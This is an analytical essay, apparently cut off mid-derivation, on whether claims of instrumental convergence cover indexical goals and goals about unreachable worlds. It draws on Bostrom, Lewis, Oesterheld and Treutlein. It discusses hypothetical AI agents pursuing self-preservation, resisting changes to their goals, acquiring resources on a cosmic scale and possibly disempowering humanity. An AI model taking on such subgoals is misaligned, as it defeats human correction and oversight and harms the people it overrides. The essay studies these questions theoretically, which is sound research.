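# Indexical single-world goals and impersonal goals in claims about instrumental convergence

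## What convergence claims say, and two ways a goal can be limited

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue some of the same means. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and a machine that proves theorems both need energy, work better with more computing power, and achieve little after someone switches them off. Writers on artificial intelligence took up the idea because it may let people predict part of what a system will do without knowing its ultimate goal.

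How good the guess is depends on which ultimate goals the claim covers. An agent may care only about what happens to itself, or it may care about paperclips no matter who makes them, as much in galaxies it can never influence as in its own factory. The best-known statement of the convergence claim leaves open whether it should cover both kinds of agent or only one.

### The thesis and its lists

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early convergence claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that persist unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In his account, such systems will try to model and improve themselves, turn their goals into utility functions (numerical scores over outcomes), act roughly like rational economic agents, protect those functions and the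 means of measuring them, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Most later discussion starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording of what he called the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis says that attaining some "instrumental values" would raise the chances of an agent's goal coming about "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and instrumental values, or more plainly "convergent subgoals", are means to it. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for these subgoals. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent subgoal for people in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody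 would say that people have a drive to do it.

He listed five such subgoals. The first is self-preservation, because an agent can usually do more for a goal that concerns the future if the agent is still around. The second is goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to serve its present goal next year if it still has that goal then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to the goal. The other three are cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning makes for better decisions; technological perfection, because better tools let the agent get more of what it wants from the same inputs; and resource acquisition, because mature technology could let the agent put matter, energy, space and time to almost any use.

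Bostrom himself gives exceptions to all five. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent that others can inspect may gain by changing its goals, for instance by coming to value keeping promises for its own sake, so that partners will trust it. An agent that starts late may find that rivals have already taken all the accessible resources.

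These exceptions show that the thesis leaves three things unspecified. Bostrom's sentence refers to a "wide" set of final goals and a "wide" set of situations without specifying either. Getting from "this would help" to "the agent will do it" also requires a decision rule, a way of ranking acts given a goal and a situation. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, gives a half-formal version that includes all three. It defines a class of strategies X as convergent if, for many utility functions U and many situations S, the policy π with the highest E[U | S, π], the expected score given the situation and the policy, is in X. Changing the set of utility functions, the set of situations or the way the expectation is computed may change which strategies are convergent. Other formal versions also have to specify all three, but do so differently.

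The dispute over scope concerns the set of final goals, the U's. Bostrom's own examples vary widely in subject. They include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever, and maximising the number of paperclips in the agent's "future lightcone", the region that a signal leaving now could still reach at the speed of light. He also considered very limited goals and found that convergence mostly still holds. He argued that a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet would still have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, because it could use the surplus to build computers that work out the best use of the planet and ever stronger defences around it. This would take little initial effort, since one self-replicating probe is enough to start the process. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to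 check repeatedly that it really has 32, as long as checking doesn't sacrifice anything it cares about.

That covers goals about fewer things or a smaller place. It doesn't cover a goal about one particular running program rather than its duplicates, or a goal that extends past everything the agent can influence. Stating these two kinds of goal precisely requires some concepts that come mostly from a debate in the philosophy of mind unrelated to machines.

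### Knowing everything except which one is oneself

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped to fix the sack. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but only the thought "*I* am making a mess" changed what he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains why no name or description can replace "I" in that thought. If Perry had forgotten his own name, he could believe that John Perry was making a mess and go on chasing John Perry round the counter.

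The word "I" is an indexical, a word whose reference shifts with the speaker, like "here" and "now". Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gives an extreme example involving two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every fact about their world that an encyclopaedia could contain, but neither knows which god he is. If one of them learned "I am here, on the tallest mountain", he would learn something new, even though he already knew every impersonal fact.

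David Lewis then made the same argument about desire, which is the part that bears on goals. He imagined that the two gods want their world to be exactly as it is, but neither cares which god he is. What they want of the world is already as specific as it could be. If one of them came to want to be the god with the manna, he would want something more, but how he wanted the world to be would not change.

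A second case turns this into a decision problem. Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in a library. He has worked out from his reading that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. One is in the stacks at Stanford, where the way out is down, and the other is in the Widener library at Harvard, where the way out is up. In a world where both men go down, the outcome is good for Lingens if he is the man at Stanford, but not if he is the man at Widener. Both men are in the same world, so a score for the world as a whole cannot distinguish the two cases.

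The remedy is to attach scores to centred worlds. A possible world is a complete way everything could be, and a centred world is a possible world with one position in it marked as "you are here". Lewis took the device from W. V. Quine, who had wondered how to describe what a cat chased by a dog wants, given that in some worlds one such cat is safe on a roof while another just like it is in the dog's jaws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a centred world as a triple of a world, a time and an individual, where the time and the individual make up the mark.

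A goal is then a function u(w, c) that scores world w as seen from centre c. The goal is impersonal if, in every world, u(w, c) = u(w, c′) for any two centres c and c′. "That there be paperclips" is an example. If the score differs between centres in at least one world, the goal is indexical, as with "that I survive" or Lingens's "that I get out". Lewis thought that decision theory needs almost no change to accommodate this, since probabilities and utilities can be assigned to centred worlds instead of worlds. That was a little optimistic, because the rules for revising beliefs over time do run into problems, but it is enough for stating what an agent wants.

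Not everyone accepts Lewis's diagnosis. Perry located the peculiarity in how an agent holds a belief, and treated the thing believed as an ordinary proposition. Other philosophers doubt that there is any special category here, and Perry (2022) was still defending the claim that there is in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*. The question of convergence doesn't depend on settling this dispute. Suppose two machines run the same program with the goal "that I keep running". If only one machine can stay on, the two instances (an instance is one running agent at one place and time) will work against each other, even though their code and the wording of their goal are identical. Any theory has to account for this conflict. If the goal is instead "that there be paperclips", the instances can disagree only about how to get them.

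### Whose outcomes, and where

An indexical goal, such as the agent's own survival, limits *whose* outcomes matter. A goal can also limit *where* outcomes matter. A single-world goal counts only outcomes in the universe that the agent can causally affect, while an all-worlds goal also counts outcomes in places the agent could never affect. "World" here means roughly "causally reachable universe", which is narrower than a philosopher's possible world because a possible world also includes galaxies nobody can reach.

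A goal can have either limit without the other, so a single paperclip goal has four versions, with both limits, either one, or neither. The two limits are easy to treat as one because ordinary self-interest has both. A person who wants a long life wants it for themselves and in their own world.

| | Only the reachable universe matters | Everywhere matters |
|---|---|---|
| **Only this instance's paperclips matter** | "That I make as many paperclips as possible within my reach." | "That I, and anyone anywhere who acts for me, make as many paperclips as possible." |
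| **Anyone's paperclips matter** | "That there be as many paperclips as possible in the part of the universe I can affect." | "That there be as many paperclips as possible." |

This grid applies Lewis's way of describing desires to the goals in Bostrom's thesis, though neither of them draws it. Two thought experiments show that it marks real differences. Suppose someone offers to shut an instance down and start ten copies of it in the next building, each as good at making paperclips as the original. The deal is bad for an agent in the top row, because the copies' paperclips are not its own, but very good for an agent in the bottom row. Now suppose the same agents learn, on conclusive theoretical grounds, that a galaxy permanently out of reach is full of paperclips. This is neither good nor bad news for agents in the left column. It can be good news for agents in the right column even though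 they can do nothing about it, but for those in the top row, only if someone out there is acting for the instance.

The top right version is the strangest. A running instance of a program makes its paperclips within its own reach, so at first sight it has none elsewhere to count. The version has content only if something beyond that reach can stand in for the instance. This could be a distant agent that has worked out that such an instance probably exists and makes paperclips on its behalf, or a later continuation of the instance in a part of reality that has since split off. The version is worth including mainly because it shows that "indexical" and "local" are different properties.

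Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, with its lightcone, belongs at the bottom left. Many other statements of the example could fit either of the two bottom versions. Arbital, for instance, supposes that the stars reachable before they cross the cosmological horizon would yield 10^55 paperclips. This figure is how many paperclips the agent could make, and it doesn't settle whether the agent would also care about paperclips beyond the horizon.

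The bottom left version refers to "the part of the universe I can affect", which contains an "I". Two paperclip maximisers in galaxies far enough apart have different lightcones, so the same wording makes them want different regions filled with paperclips. By the test with centres, the goal is therefore indexical in its "where" but not in its "whose". The difference is negligible for two machines in one building. It matters only if copies exist at great distances, and whether they do is a question about physics and metaphysics.

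### What would supply copies and unreachable places

A copy of an agent is another instance that runs the same program, and the most ordinary way to make one is with a copy command. Bostrom observed that software agents can easily switch bodies or make exact duplicates of themselves. He concluded that preserving one particular implementation need not be an important subgoal for them, as long as the goal itself lasts. This holds for goals in the bottom row, such as wanting paperclips no matter who makes them. It does not hold for an agent that wants *this* instance to continue, because a duplicate is a different instance.

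Simulation would be another source. Bostrom noted that a superintelligent agent might assign substantial probability to living in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. If it does live in one, the same program might be running both inside and outside a simulation, or in many simulations at once, and an instance could not tell from its inputs which it was. He added that the possibility of being simulated could create other convergent reasons, depending on what sorts of simulation the agent thinks likely.

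The existence of unreachable places is less speculative than the existence of distant copies. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so remote regions are drifting permanently out of reach, as Bostrom pointed out when discussing space colonisation. On standard cosmology, a great deal of matter will always be beyond the influence of any agent on Earth. Distant copies should exist there if space is infinite, matter fills it in much the same way everywhere, and a region of finite size can be in only finitely many distinguishable states. Nearly every arrangement that occurs once should then occur again somewhere, including a computer running a given program on given inputs. Cosmologists do not know whether space is infinite. An infinite universe also makes trouble for the bottom right goal, since the total number of paperclips in it may already be infinite, and the agent would need some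 other way to rank outcomes with more paperclips as better.

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics also implies that an agent can have copies. It holds that all the possible results of a quantum event occur, in separate branches that then have practically no influence on one another. An agent that observes such an event has successors in every branch. The agent can affect all the branches before the split, but each successor can affect only its own. Outcomes in the other branches therefore become unreachable, even though the agent's goal has not changed.

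Lewis held the most extravagant of these hypotheses, modal realism, on which every way that things could be is a way that some world is. He took other possible worlds to be "big concrete particulars, of which this world of ours is one". Copies then exist in endless supply, all of them out of reach. But a goal about the total across Lewis's worlds could not guide action, because everything possible happens in some world whatever anybody does, so nothing could raise the total. Lewis understood ordinary impersonal desires differently. He compared a saintly crusader, who wants to live in a world without avoidable misery, to a snob who wants to live in a better part of town. Both want a nice spot, the crusader in the space of possibilities and the snob in ordinary space. An all-worlds goal can therefore guide action only if its "worlds" are distant regions or quantum branches, where the totals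 could have been different.

### Correlated choice

A prisoner's dilemma between identical programs provides the best-known reason to think that it isn't pointless for an agent to have goals about a place that no act can reach.

One program runs on two computers in separate rooms, with the same inputs and no means of communication. Each instance's goal is to get paperclips for itself. Each has a left button that gives it one paperclip and a right button that gives the other instance three. If both press right, they get three each, and if both press left, they get one each. If only one presses left, it gets four and the other gets none. Pressing left always gets an instance one more paperclip than pressing right would, whatever the other does, but both instances get fewer if they both press left than if they both press right.

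This would be the ordinary dilemma, except that the program and the inputs are the same in both rooms. If the program has no random element, both instances must press the same button, so the four-and-none outcome cannot happen. An instance that settles on the right button can conclude that its twin is settling on it too, though no signal passes between them. This is a correlated choice, meaning a choice by another agent that is evidence about one's own or that follows from the same reasoning. Exact copies are the clearest case, and agents that merely reason alike give each other weaker evidence. An acausal consideration is a reason to act that rests on such a link, or on someone's prediction of the act, rather than on what the act causes.

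The main decision rules differ on whether acausal considerations should influence an agent's choice. Causal decision theory ranks acts by the outcomes they cause, so it favours the left button. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by the outcomes the agent should expect given that it performs them, so it favours the right. Updateless decision theory follows the plan that looked best before the agent learned where and who it is. It also favours the right button, because "press right, whichever room this turns out to be" is a better plan than "press left".

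The disagreement arises only because the goal is indexical. If both instances instead had the impersonal goal that there be as many paperclips as possible, no matter whose, they would face no dilemma. The right button would add three to the total and the left would add one, whatever the twin did, so all three rules would recommend pressing right.

The evidence does not weaken with distance. If the second computer is beyond the cosmological horizon, no button can deliver paperclips to it, but the first instance's decision is still evidence about what the second decides. Each could then do some good, where it is, by the other's standards. Bostrom raises this possibility in a footnote. He writes that an agent that follows evidential decision theory might believe there are others like it in the universe and treat its own actions as evidence about theirs. It might therefore adopt a new final goal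 that is altruistic towards those agents, because doing so would be evidence that they had done likewise. He adds that it could get an equivalent result without changing its goals, by choosing at each moment to act as if it had the new ones. The footnote is attached to his list of exceptions to goal-content integrity, so by his own account an agent might set aside one of the five subgoals because of agents it will never meet.

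## The view that the thesis concerns one agent in one reachable universe

Bostrom mentions evidential agents only in a footnote, and there is a good case for treating them as peripheral. On the narrow view, the convergence thesis is about what one agent does when it wants something to happen in the universe it can affect. Goals that extend beyond that universe may be coherent and interesting, but the thesis was never meant to cover them.

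The view appeared in early 2026 in an online argument about whether a future superintelligence might blackmail people who lived before it, using only their ability to foresee the threat. One participant feared that such blackmail would be a convergent subgoal. Another replied that acausal considerations aren't instrumentally convergent "in the usual sense". The second participant granted that an effective agent could take such considerations seriously, and denied only that agents do so by default. A causal agent might have reason to rewrite itself to honour some acausal deals, but only those that start after the rewrite. The first participant answered that the usual sense implicitly excludes goals about many copies and many worlds.

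The second participant argued from the agent's decision rule, since an agent that starts out with causal decision theory ignores correlated choices whatever it wants. A better argument for the narrow view starts from the agent's goal and works even for an agent that takes correlated choices into account.

### What the usual arguments take for granted

Bostrom argues for his five subgoals mostly on the grounds that they help the agent act later, and his largest prediction also concerns what the agent itself would do. A superintelligence with no serious rivals, which he calls a singleton, would send out self-replicating probes and build a sphere of infrastructure that grows at some fraction of the speed of light. It would stop only when cosmic expansion made it physically impossible to acquire anything more. The prediction therefore covers only the reachable universe.

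Bostrom wanted the thesis to help predict what a superintelligence will want, and he lists three ways to make such predictions. If its designers are competent, one can look at the goals they tried to give it. If engineers copied it from a human brain, it may have kept that person's motives. The third way is to look at convergent instrumental reasons, which are most useful when an observer has neither of these sources of information.

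An observer in that position needs facts that are easy to find. Knowing that factories run on electricity is enough to predict that a paperclip maximiser will want electricity. To predict what the same machine will do for the sake of an agent in an unreachable universe, the observer would need to know what that agent wants, what it can make and how it reasons. Nobody can observe any of this, so the machine would have to guess, and the observer would have to guess what the machine had guessed.

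The narrow view also lets us make predictions without first settling whether space is infinite or whether quantum events really produce branches. For example, electricity is useful to a machine that wants paperclips within its reach, whether there is one universe or infinitely many.

### Why distant choices drop out

So far this shows only that unreachable agents would complicate predictions. It doesn't show that a single-world agent can ignore them, because correlated choices can link agents at any distance. Such correlations generally have a common cause in the past, according to *Roko's basilisk*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki. If two universes have no shared past, only their similar reasoning connects the agents.

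Suppose that this is enough, and that the agent follows evidential decision theory, so that it does care what its acts are evidence for. Let a be an act, h a way things could go in the universe the agent can reach, and e a way they could go everywhere else. If the goal adds up value over places, the expected value of the act is

V(a) = Σ P(h | a) · u(h) + w · Σ P(e | a) · v(e)

The first sum covers the possible outcomes here, each scored by u, and the second covers the possible outcomes elsewhere, each scored by v. The goal's weight on outcomes elsewhere is w, which is 1 for an all-worlds goal and 0 for a single-world goal.

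A correlated choice in an unreachable universe changes P(e | a), because an agent that does a should expect distant agents who reason like it to do something similar, and so should expect different outcomes where they are. The correlation doesn't change P(h | a), because nothing those agents do has any effect here. When w is 0, the second sum disappears, however strong the correlation is, however many distant agents there are and however much they could make. This holds even if values don't add up, because a single-world goal is by definition a score for h that ignores e, so only P(h | a) affects its expected value.

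The derivation requires that the isolation run both ways and that the agent know which universe it is in. The first condition can fail if the agent runs in a simulation, because the programmer might be out of the agent's reach and still be able to change its world. The programmer's choices would then affect P(h | a). The second can fail for an updateless agent, which ranks plans from a standpoint where it may not yet know which universe it is in. The result therefore holds for causal and evidential decision theory but not automatically for updateless decision theory.

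The first condition helps assess a suggestion in a reader's comment on *Acausal normalcy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader wondered whether pursuing resources might lead AI systems to ask whether they live in a simulation, and whether they could trade with "higher levels or other branches", but was highly unsure about it. For a single-world agent, the suggestion seems half right. Whoever runs a simulation could in principle provide more computing power, so the agent has a reason to wonder about them. But a partner in a quantum branch that has already split off can't give the agent anything. Trading with that partner might produce more paperclips in the other branch, but the agent's goal doesn't include those.

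### Clips and staples

This example shows how much depends on w. Agents A and B live in separate universes, and neither can affect the other's. Each has 100 units of resources and must spend them all on one product. A wants paperclips and B wants staples, but each agent's universe is better for making what the other wants. One unit makes 1 paperclip or 3 staples in A's universe, and 3 paperclips or 1 staple in B's.

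If each agent makes what it wants, A's universe ends up with 100 clips and B's with 100 staples. If each makes what the other wants, A's universe ends up with 300 staples and B's with 300 clips. For an agent that counts its favourite product everywhere, the second result is three times as good. Nothing passes between the universes, and neither agent learns what the other did.

Let p be the chance that B makes clips given that A makes staples, and let q be the chance that B makes clips given that A makes clips. The gap between p and q measures how much A can infer about B's choice from its own.

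Suppose A counts clips everywhere. If it makes staples, it has no clips at home and can expect 300p clips in B's universe. If it makes clips, it has 100 at home and can expect another 300q in B's universe. Making staples is better when 300p exceeds 100 + 300q, that is, when p − q exceeds 1/3. If A instead counts only clips at home, making staples is worth 0 and making clips is worth 100, so making clips is better whatever p and q are.

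| p | q | Clips everywhere count: A makes staples | Clips everywhere count: A makes clips | Only clips at home count: A makes staples | Only clips at home count: A makes clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 300 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 270 | 130 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 180 | 220 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 150 | 250 | 0 | 100 |

The top row is the case most favourable to cooperation, since B is certain to do for A whatever A does for B. Even then, an A that counts only clips in its own universe still makes clips. If it cooperated, it would give up 100 of those clips, and the 300 extra clips certain to accompany that sacrifice would be in B's universe, where they don't count towards its goal.

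To cooperate, an agent has to care about the other universe and believe that its own choice is good evidence about what happens there. The bottom two rows show that if A's choice gives it little or no evidence about B's, A makes clips whichever goal it has.

The result can hold even if A cares about clips in other universes, because A may doubt that agents like B exist there. Suppose that A gives a distant clip a weight w between 0 and 1, and expects n agents in B's position, each with the same p and q. Making staples is then worth 300nwp and making clips is worth 100 + 300nwq, so A cooperates when nw(p − q) is greater than 1/3. If A thinks there is only a one in four chance that a single B exists, n is 1/4, and A makes clips even if it gives distant clips full weight and the correlation is perfect.

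The formula also implies that a goal mostly about the reachable universe may not be narrow enough to make distant choices irrelevant. If A gives distant clips a thousandth of the weight of clips at home but expects a thousand agents like B, then nw is 1, and A behaves exactly as it would with full weight and one B. In an infinite universe, n could be enormous. The conclusion that distant choices are irrelevant is therefore safe only if w is exactly zero or so small that nw is also tiny.

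A's goal also determines which information is valuable to it. Bostrom notes that in formal models, the value of information is the expected value of the best decision made with it minus that of the best decision made without it. Information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing. Suppose A thinks it equally likely that p and q are 0.9 and 0.1 or that both are 0.5. If A counts clips everywhere and must choose without knowing which, making staples is better, with an expected 210 clips against 190. If it can find out first, it makes staples in the first case, for an expected 270 clips, and clips in the second, for 250, which averages 260. A should therefore be willing to give up as many as 50 clips to learn how closely B's reasoning follows its own. If A counts only clips at home, it makes clips in both cases and shouldn't give up any to find out. It also has no reason to improve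 its reasoning about agents in universes it can't reach, unless studying them teaches it something about its own universe.

### One universe does the work, not one agent

The narrow view limits the thesis to one agent and to one reachable universe, and only the second limit has affected the result so far. When A and B are in separate universes, making staples scores 0 and making clips scores 100, whether A wants clips that it makes itself or clips that anyone makes in its universe. If A keeps the one-agent limit but drops the universe limit, so that it wants clips made by itself or by anyone anywhere on its behalf, the clips that B makes for A's sake count again and A has a reason to make staples.

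The instance limit begins to matter when the agents share a universe. Suppose B is in a sealed workshop one valley away, with the same materials and abilities as before. A can't influence B's choice in time, but the valley is part of the universe that A can affect, so a goal about clips in that universe counts B's clips, and the single-world limit no longer excludes anything. The values are again 300p and 100 + 300q, and an evidential A cooperates when p − q is greater than 1/3. If A wants only clips that it makes itself, the values go back to 0 and 100.

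Even then, correlated choices can matter to an agent that wants something for itself. Each of the two instances in separate rooms wanted clips for itself, and its twin's choice mattered because the twin's button could give it clips.

The two restrictions in the narrow view therefore need separate arguments. The arguments about what an observer can find out, and about avoiding assumptions about cosmology, support leaving out places that no agent here can reach. They give much less support for leaving out other instances of an agent, because a second instance of a program may be running on the next computer, where an observer can count it without a theory of other worlds. One argument for restricting the thesis to goals about a single instance might be that such goals are common, which is a claim about actual agents.

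### Whether usage can settle the range

Even if the participant in the 2026 argument was right that people who talk about instrumental convergence nearly always have single-world goals in mind, it wouldn't follow that the thesis should cover only those goals. People nearly always talk about paperclips too, but the thesis isn't limited to goals about paperclips. Bostrom introduces it as a claim about means that are useful for "almost any final goal", which on its face doesn't exclude goals about distant galaxies.

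The standard examples are also weaker evidence about usage than they seem. The weight w affects a choice only if the agent's acts are evidence about what happens elsewhere. If they aren't, and clips simply add up, A makes 100 clips at home whether or not it cares about the rest of reality. Both kinds of goal then lead to the same behaviour, so writers who weren't thinking about correlated choices had no need to say which kind they meant, and may never have decided.

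A defender might instead appeal to physics to justify the narrow range. Whatever an agent wants, its plans can only change the reachable universe, so perhaps the thesis is really about plans and the scope of the goal doesn't matter. Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, argues against a general version of this idea, on which convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and not about how an AI chooses among them. He imagines having only a few minutes in a hallway with apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind a one-way door at the other. The building makes it impossible to have both fruits, but which one he goes for depends on what he wants and how he decides.

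Turner's argument also applies to A, although he wasn't writing about other universes. Physics gives A the same two options, 100 clips in its own universe or 300 staples, whichever goal it has. A may choose the staples if it counts clips in every universe, but not if it counts only those in its own. The limits of A's reach therefore determine its options but not its choice. Turner also points out that "most" in instrumental convergence ranges over AI goals, so someone has to specify which goals those are.

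Defenders of the narrow view can best reply by conceding all of this and asking what people need the thesis for. It is used most prominently in what Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the argument from power-seeking, which holds that artificial agents may try to acquire power and may disempower humanity in the process. Thorstad argues that this argument rests on a strong version of the thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough. The people such an agent might disempower, and everything it could take from them, are in the part of the universe it can reach, so the thesis has to predict what agents do with their surroundings. Anyone who hopes to answer Thorstad has reason to start with single-world goals, where the prediction depends on the fewest unknowns.

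For the same purpose, the omission matters fairly little, at least in the example. A uses up all 100 units whether it makes clips or staples. If some of those units belonged to someone else, the owner has lost them in either case and will hardly care what A made from them. It is less clear whether this holds for other subgoals and other kinds of deal.

This reply seems right, but it makes the narrow range a choice that suits one purpose. The narrow range wouldn't help someone who wanted to know how agents in separate universes would treat one another, and it doesn't support predictions about agents whose goals it excludes. If engineers built an A that counted clips everywhere and took correlated choices into account, an observer who assumed the narrow range would predict a hundred clips but might find three hundred staples.

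## The view that goals about all copies and worlds belong in the range

The goal of making as many paperclips as possible includes no exception for paperclips made by other copies of the machine or in other worlds. On the wide view, the convergence thesis should cover such goals without narrowing them. Anyone who wants to exclude them has to add a restriction to the thesis and defend it.

### A restriction that somebody has to add

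Bostrom's phrase "a wide range of final goals" does not limit the range to goals about a single world. His lightcone paperclip maximiser has a goal with that limit, but the limit is part of that goal, not of the thesis. Turning "that there be as many paperclips as possible" into a single-world goal requires adding something like "in the part of the universe I can affect", which makes the goal longer and, because of the "I", indexical.

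Unrestricted goals may still be uncommon, since a goal that is short to write down may be hard to build into a machine. But the thesis has always covered uncommon goals too. If it covers a machine whose goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, it's hard to see why it should exclude one whose goal is to have paperclips everywhere.

The wide range also adds a candidate convergent subgoal, cooperation with agents that nobody here can reach. Making staples served the goal of an agent that counted clips everywhere and whose choice was good evidence about its partner's. The same reasoning would apply equally well to an agent that wanted forests or theorems. Distant cooperation does not advance single-world goals, but Bostrom's five subgoals have exceptions too.

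One participant in the 2026 argument made a similar claim about timeless decision theory, on which an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of every computation like its own. The participant thought the theory was instrumentally convergent, but only if goals may include such things as the share of all worlds in which the agent exists. The participant conceded that if the usual sense of "convergent" excludes those goals, timeless decision theory has no particular advantage over causal decision theory. A later copy of the page shows these comments as withdrawn, so the participant may no longer hold this view. A goal about paperclips everywhere would have been a better example, because a goal about the worlds in which *the agent* exists is indexical and requires the agent to want more of itself.

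A commenter in a separate discussion of updateless decision theory reached a similar conclusion by asking what the instances of an agent have in common. The commenter worried about agents that stop caring about a possibility once they observe that it didn't happen. If an agent cares about both outcomes of a coin toss beforehand but only about the actual outcome afterwards, looking at the coin has in effect changed its values. The commenter proposed giving all the instances one fixed definition of value and letting them reason differently, coordinating as unrelated agents would. Such values would have to make sense even in worlds with other physical laws, and an agent with them would still care about situations other than its own. The commenter expected this to make acausal coordination an instrumental drive.

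That is a brief version of the wide view, but the commenter also admitted to being thoroughly confused about how to define such values. Someone else in the discussion asked how anyone knew that unrelated agents could cooperate so generally. The comment is therefore better evidence about what all-worlds values would imply than about whether agents will have them.

### From a donation game to a shared objective

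Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) gives a much fuller argument. It is about what altruists on Earth should do rather than which subgoals converge, but most of its steps apply to any agent with suitable goals.

He starts with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply with C or D without consulting each other. A reply of C gives each of the other players $2, and a reply of D gives the player who sent it $5. If everyone sends D, each player gets $5, and if everyone sends C, each gets $38. The game extends the dilemma between identical programs to more players, whose choices are less closely correlated, since the letter says only that Hofstadter picked people who reason alike. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds "superrationality".

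Oesterheld thinks this rarely matters on Earth, because people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. He imagines a postal worker who predicts replies almost perfectly and tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own reply then provides almost no further evidence about the others, and defecting is the better choice. This reasoning weakens one of the narrow view's arguments. Nobody can observe agents in unreachable places, so an agent's own choice may be among the best evidence it has about their choices.

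The next step in the argument is that such agents exist. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin argue that recent cosmology points to infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours and infinitely many that differ from it in every way physics allows. Exact copies with the same impersonal goal are useless as trading partners because they already want the same things, so the useful partners are agents that reason alike but want different things.

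Oesterheld expects many agents with different goals to share a decision theory, because decision theories are about how to pursue goals, not which goals to have. He imagines twenty sadists playing the donation game for hours of torture instead of dollars. If their choices are correlated, they have the same reason to cooperate as players who want money, even though the result is appalling. He allows that values and decision theories may be somewhat linked across the universe, but doubts that the link is strong enough to matter much.

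Trade between such agents can greatly benefit both because returns diminish. In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering is left. It can advance its own goal by 1 unit, or it can found a happy society that makes art and does science, which advances other agents' goals by 100 units. Elsewhere, an agent that loves art lives in a world full of interesting things and neglected misery. If the two agents reason alike, each has reason to expect that if it helps the other, the other will help it.

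An agent can have reason to help another agent that can't repay it. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. If A refuses to help anyone who can't repay it, A should expect C to refuse to help A for the same reason.

Oesterheld concludes that, to get all the available gains, every cooperator should maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions:

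W = λ₁U₁ + λ₂U₂ + … + λₙUₙ

Each U is one cooperator's utility function, and each λ is its weight. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves that cooperators must all use the same weighted sum to reach a Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

The weights must match, or staples are wasted. Suppose that agents in one universe value a clip at 2 staples and make clips until one more would mean making 2 fewer staples. Agents in another universe do the same with a value of 3 staples. If the first agents then made one more clip and the second made one fewer, the total number of clips would stay the same and there would be one more staple.

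If all this works, agents with very different final goals would all pursue W in their own universes. That would be a stronger kind of convergence than gathering the same resources, or anything else on Bostrom's list. An agent that wants clips would still want only clips for their own sake, but it would pursue W as a means of getting more clips elsewhere.

### Which goals can join

Not every goal gives an agent a reason to take part. Oesterheld sets out five conditions that a cooperator has to meet:

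1. It must care at least partly about states of the world, and not only about its own acts or mental states.
2. It must care about what happens in places where there may be other cooperators.
3. Other cooperators must be able to work out its values in enough detail.
4. They must have some power to promote those values.
5. The resulting compromise must leave everyone better off than no cooperation would.

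The second condition rules out single-world goals, so Oesterheld's argument doesn't conflict with the narrow view of how agents with those goals behave. He expects some agents to care almost exclusively about their own part of the multiverse, and says that cooperators elsewhere can do little or nothing for them. He bases this expectation partly on human behaviour. Most people in rich countries would rescue a child drowning in a nearby pond, but they give fairly little to charity and usually prefer local causes, even where money would do more good abroad. He infers that people are somewhat altruistic but care more about what is near.

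The fourth condition excludes many indexical goals. The players in the donation game can pay money into one another's accounts, but an agent in an unreachable universe can't similarly help an instance that wants only to survive. The distant agent can make paperclips for an agent that doesn't mind who makes them or where. The case for distant cooperation is therefore strongest for goals that are both impersonal and about all worlds, and the wide view would go too far if it included the claim that the same result holds for every goal in the range.

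### How much there is to gain

Treutlein's model, which treats this kind of cooperation as a bargaining problem, helps show how large the gains might be. He assigns one agent to each universe and gives each a type, which combines its values and its circumstances. If utilities simply add up across agents, the expected utility for an agent of type t is

EU(t) = u(t→t) + (n − 1) · Σ p(t′ | t) · u(t′→t)

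Here n is the number of agents, p(t′ | t) is the probability that an agent of type t assigns to any other agent being of type t′, and u(t′→t) is how much an agent of type t′ does for the goals of type t. When n is large, the first term hardly matters. An all-worlds agent then cares about far more than what it makes for itself in its own world, and nearly everything depends on what other agents do.

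The gains depend heavily on how common the agent thinks its partners are. Suppose some agents want clips and the rest want staples, and output of each product grows with the square root of the resources spent on it. Let b be the chance that a given distant agent is of the other type. Assume everyone's choices are perfectly correlated and every agent spends a share s of its resources on the other type's product. An agent then expects a distant agent to produce (1 − b)√(1 − s) + b√s of the product the first agent wants. This is largest when s = b² / (b² + (1 − b)²).

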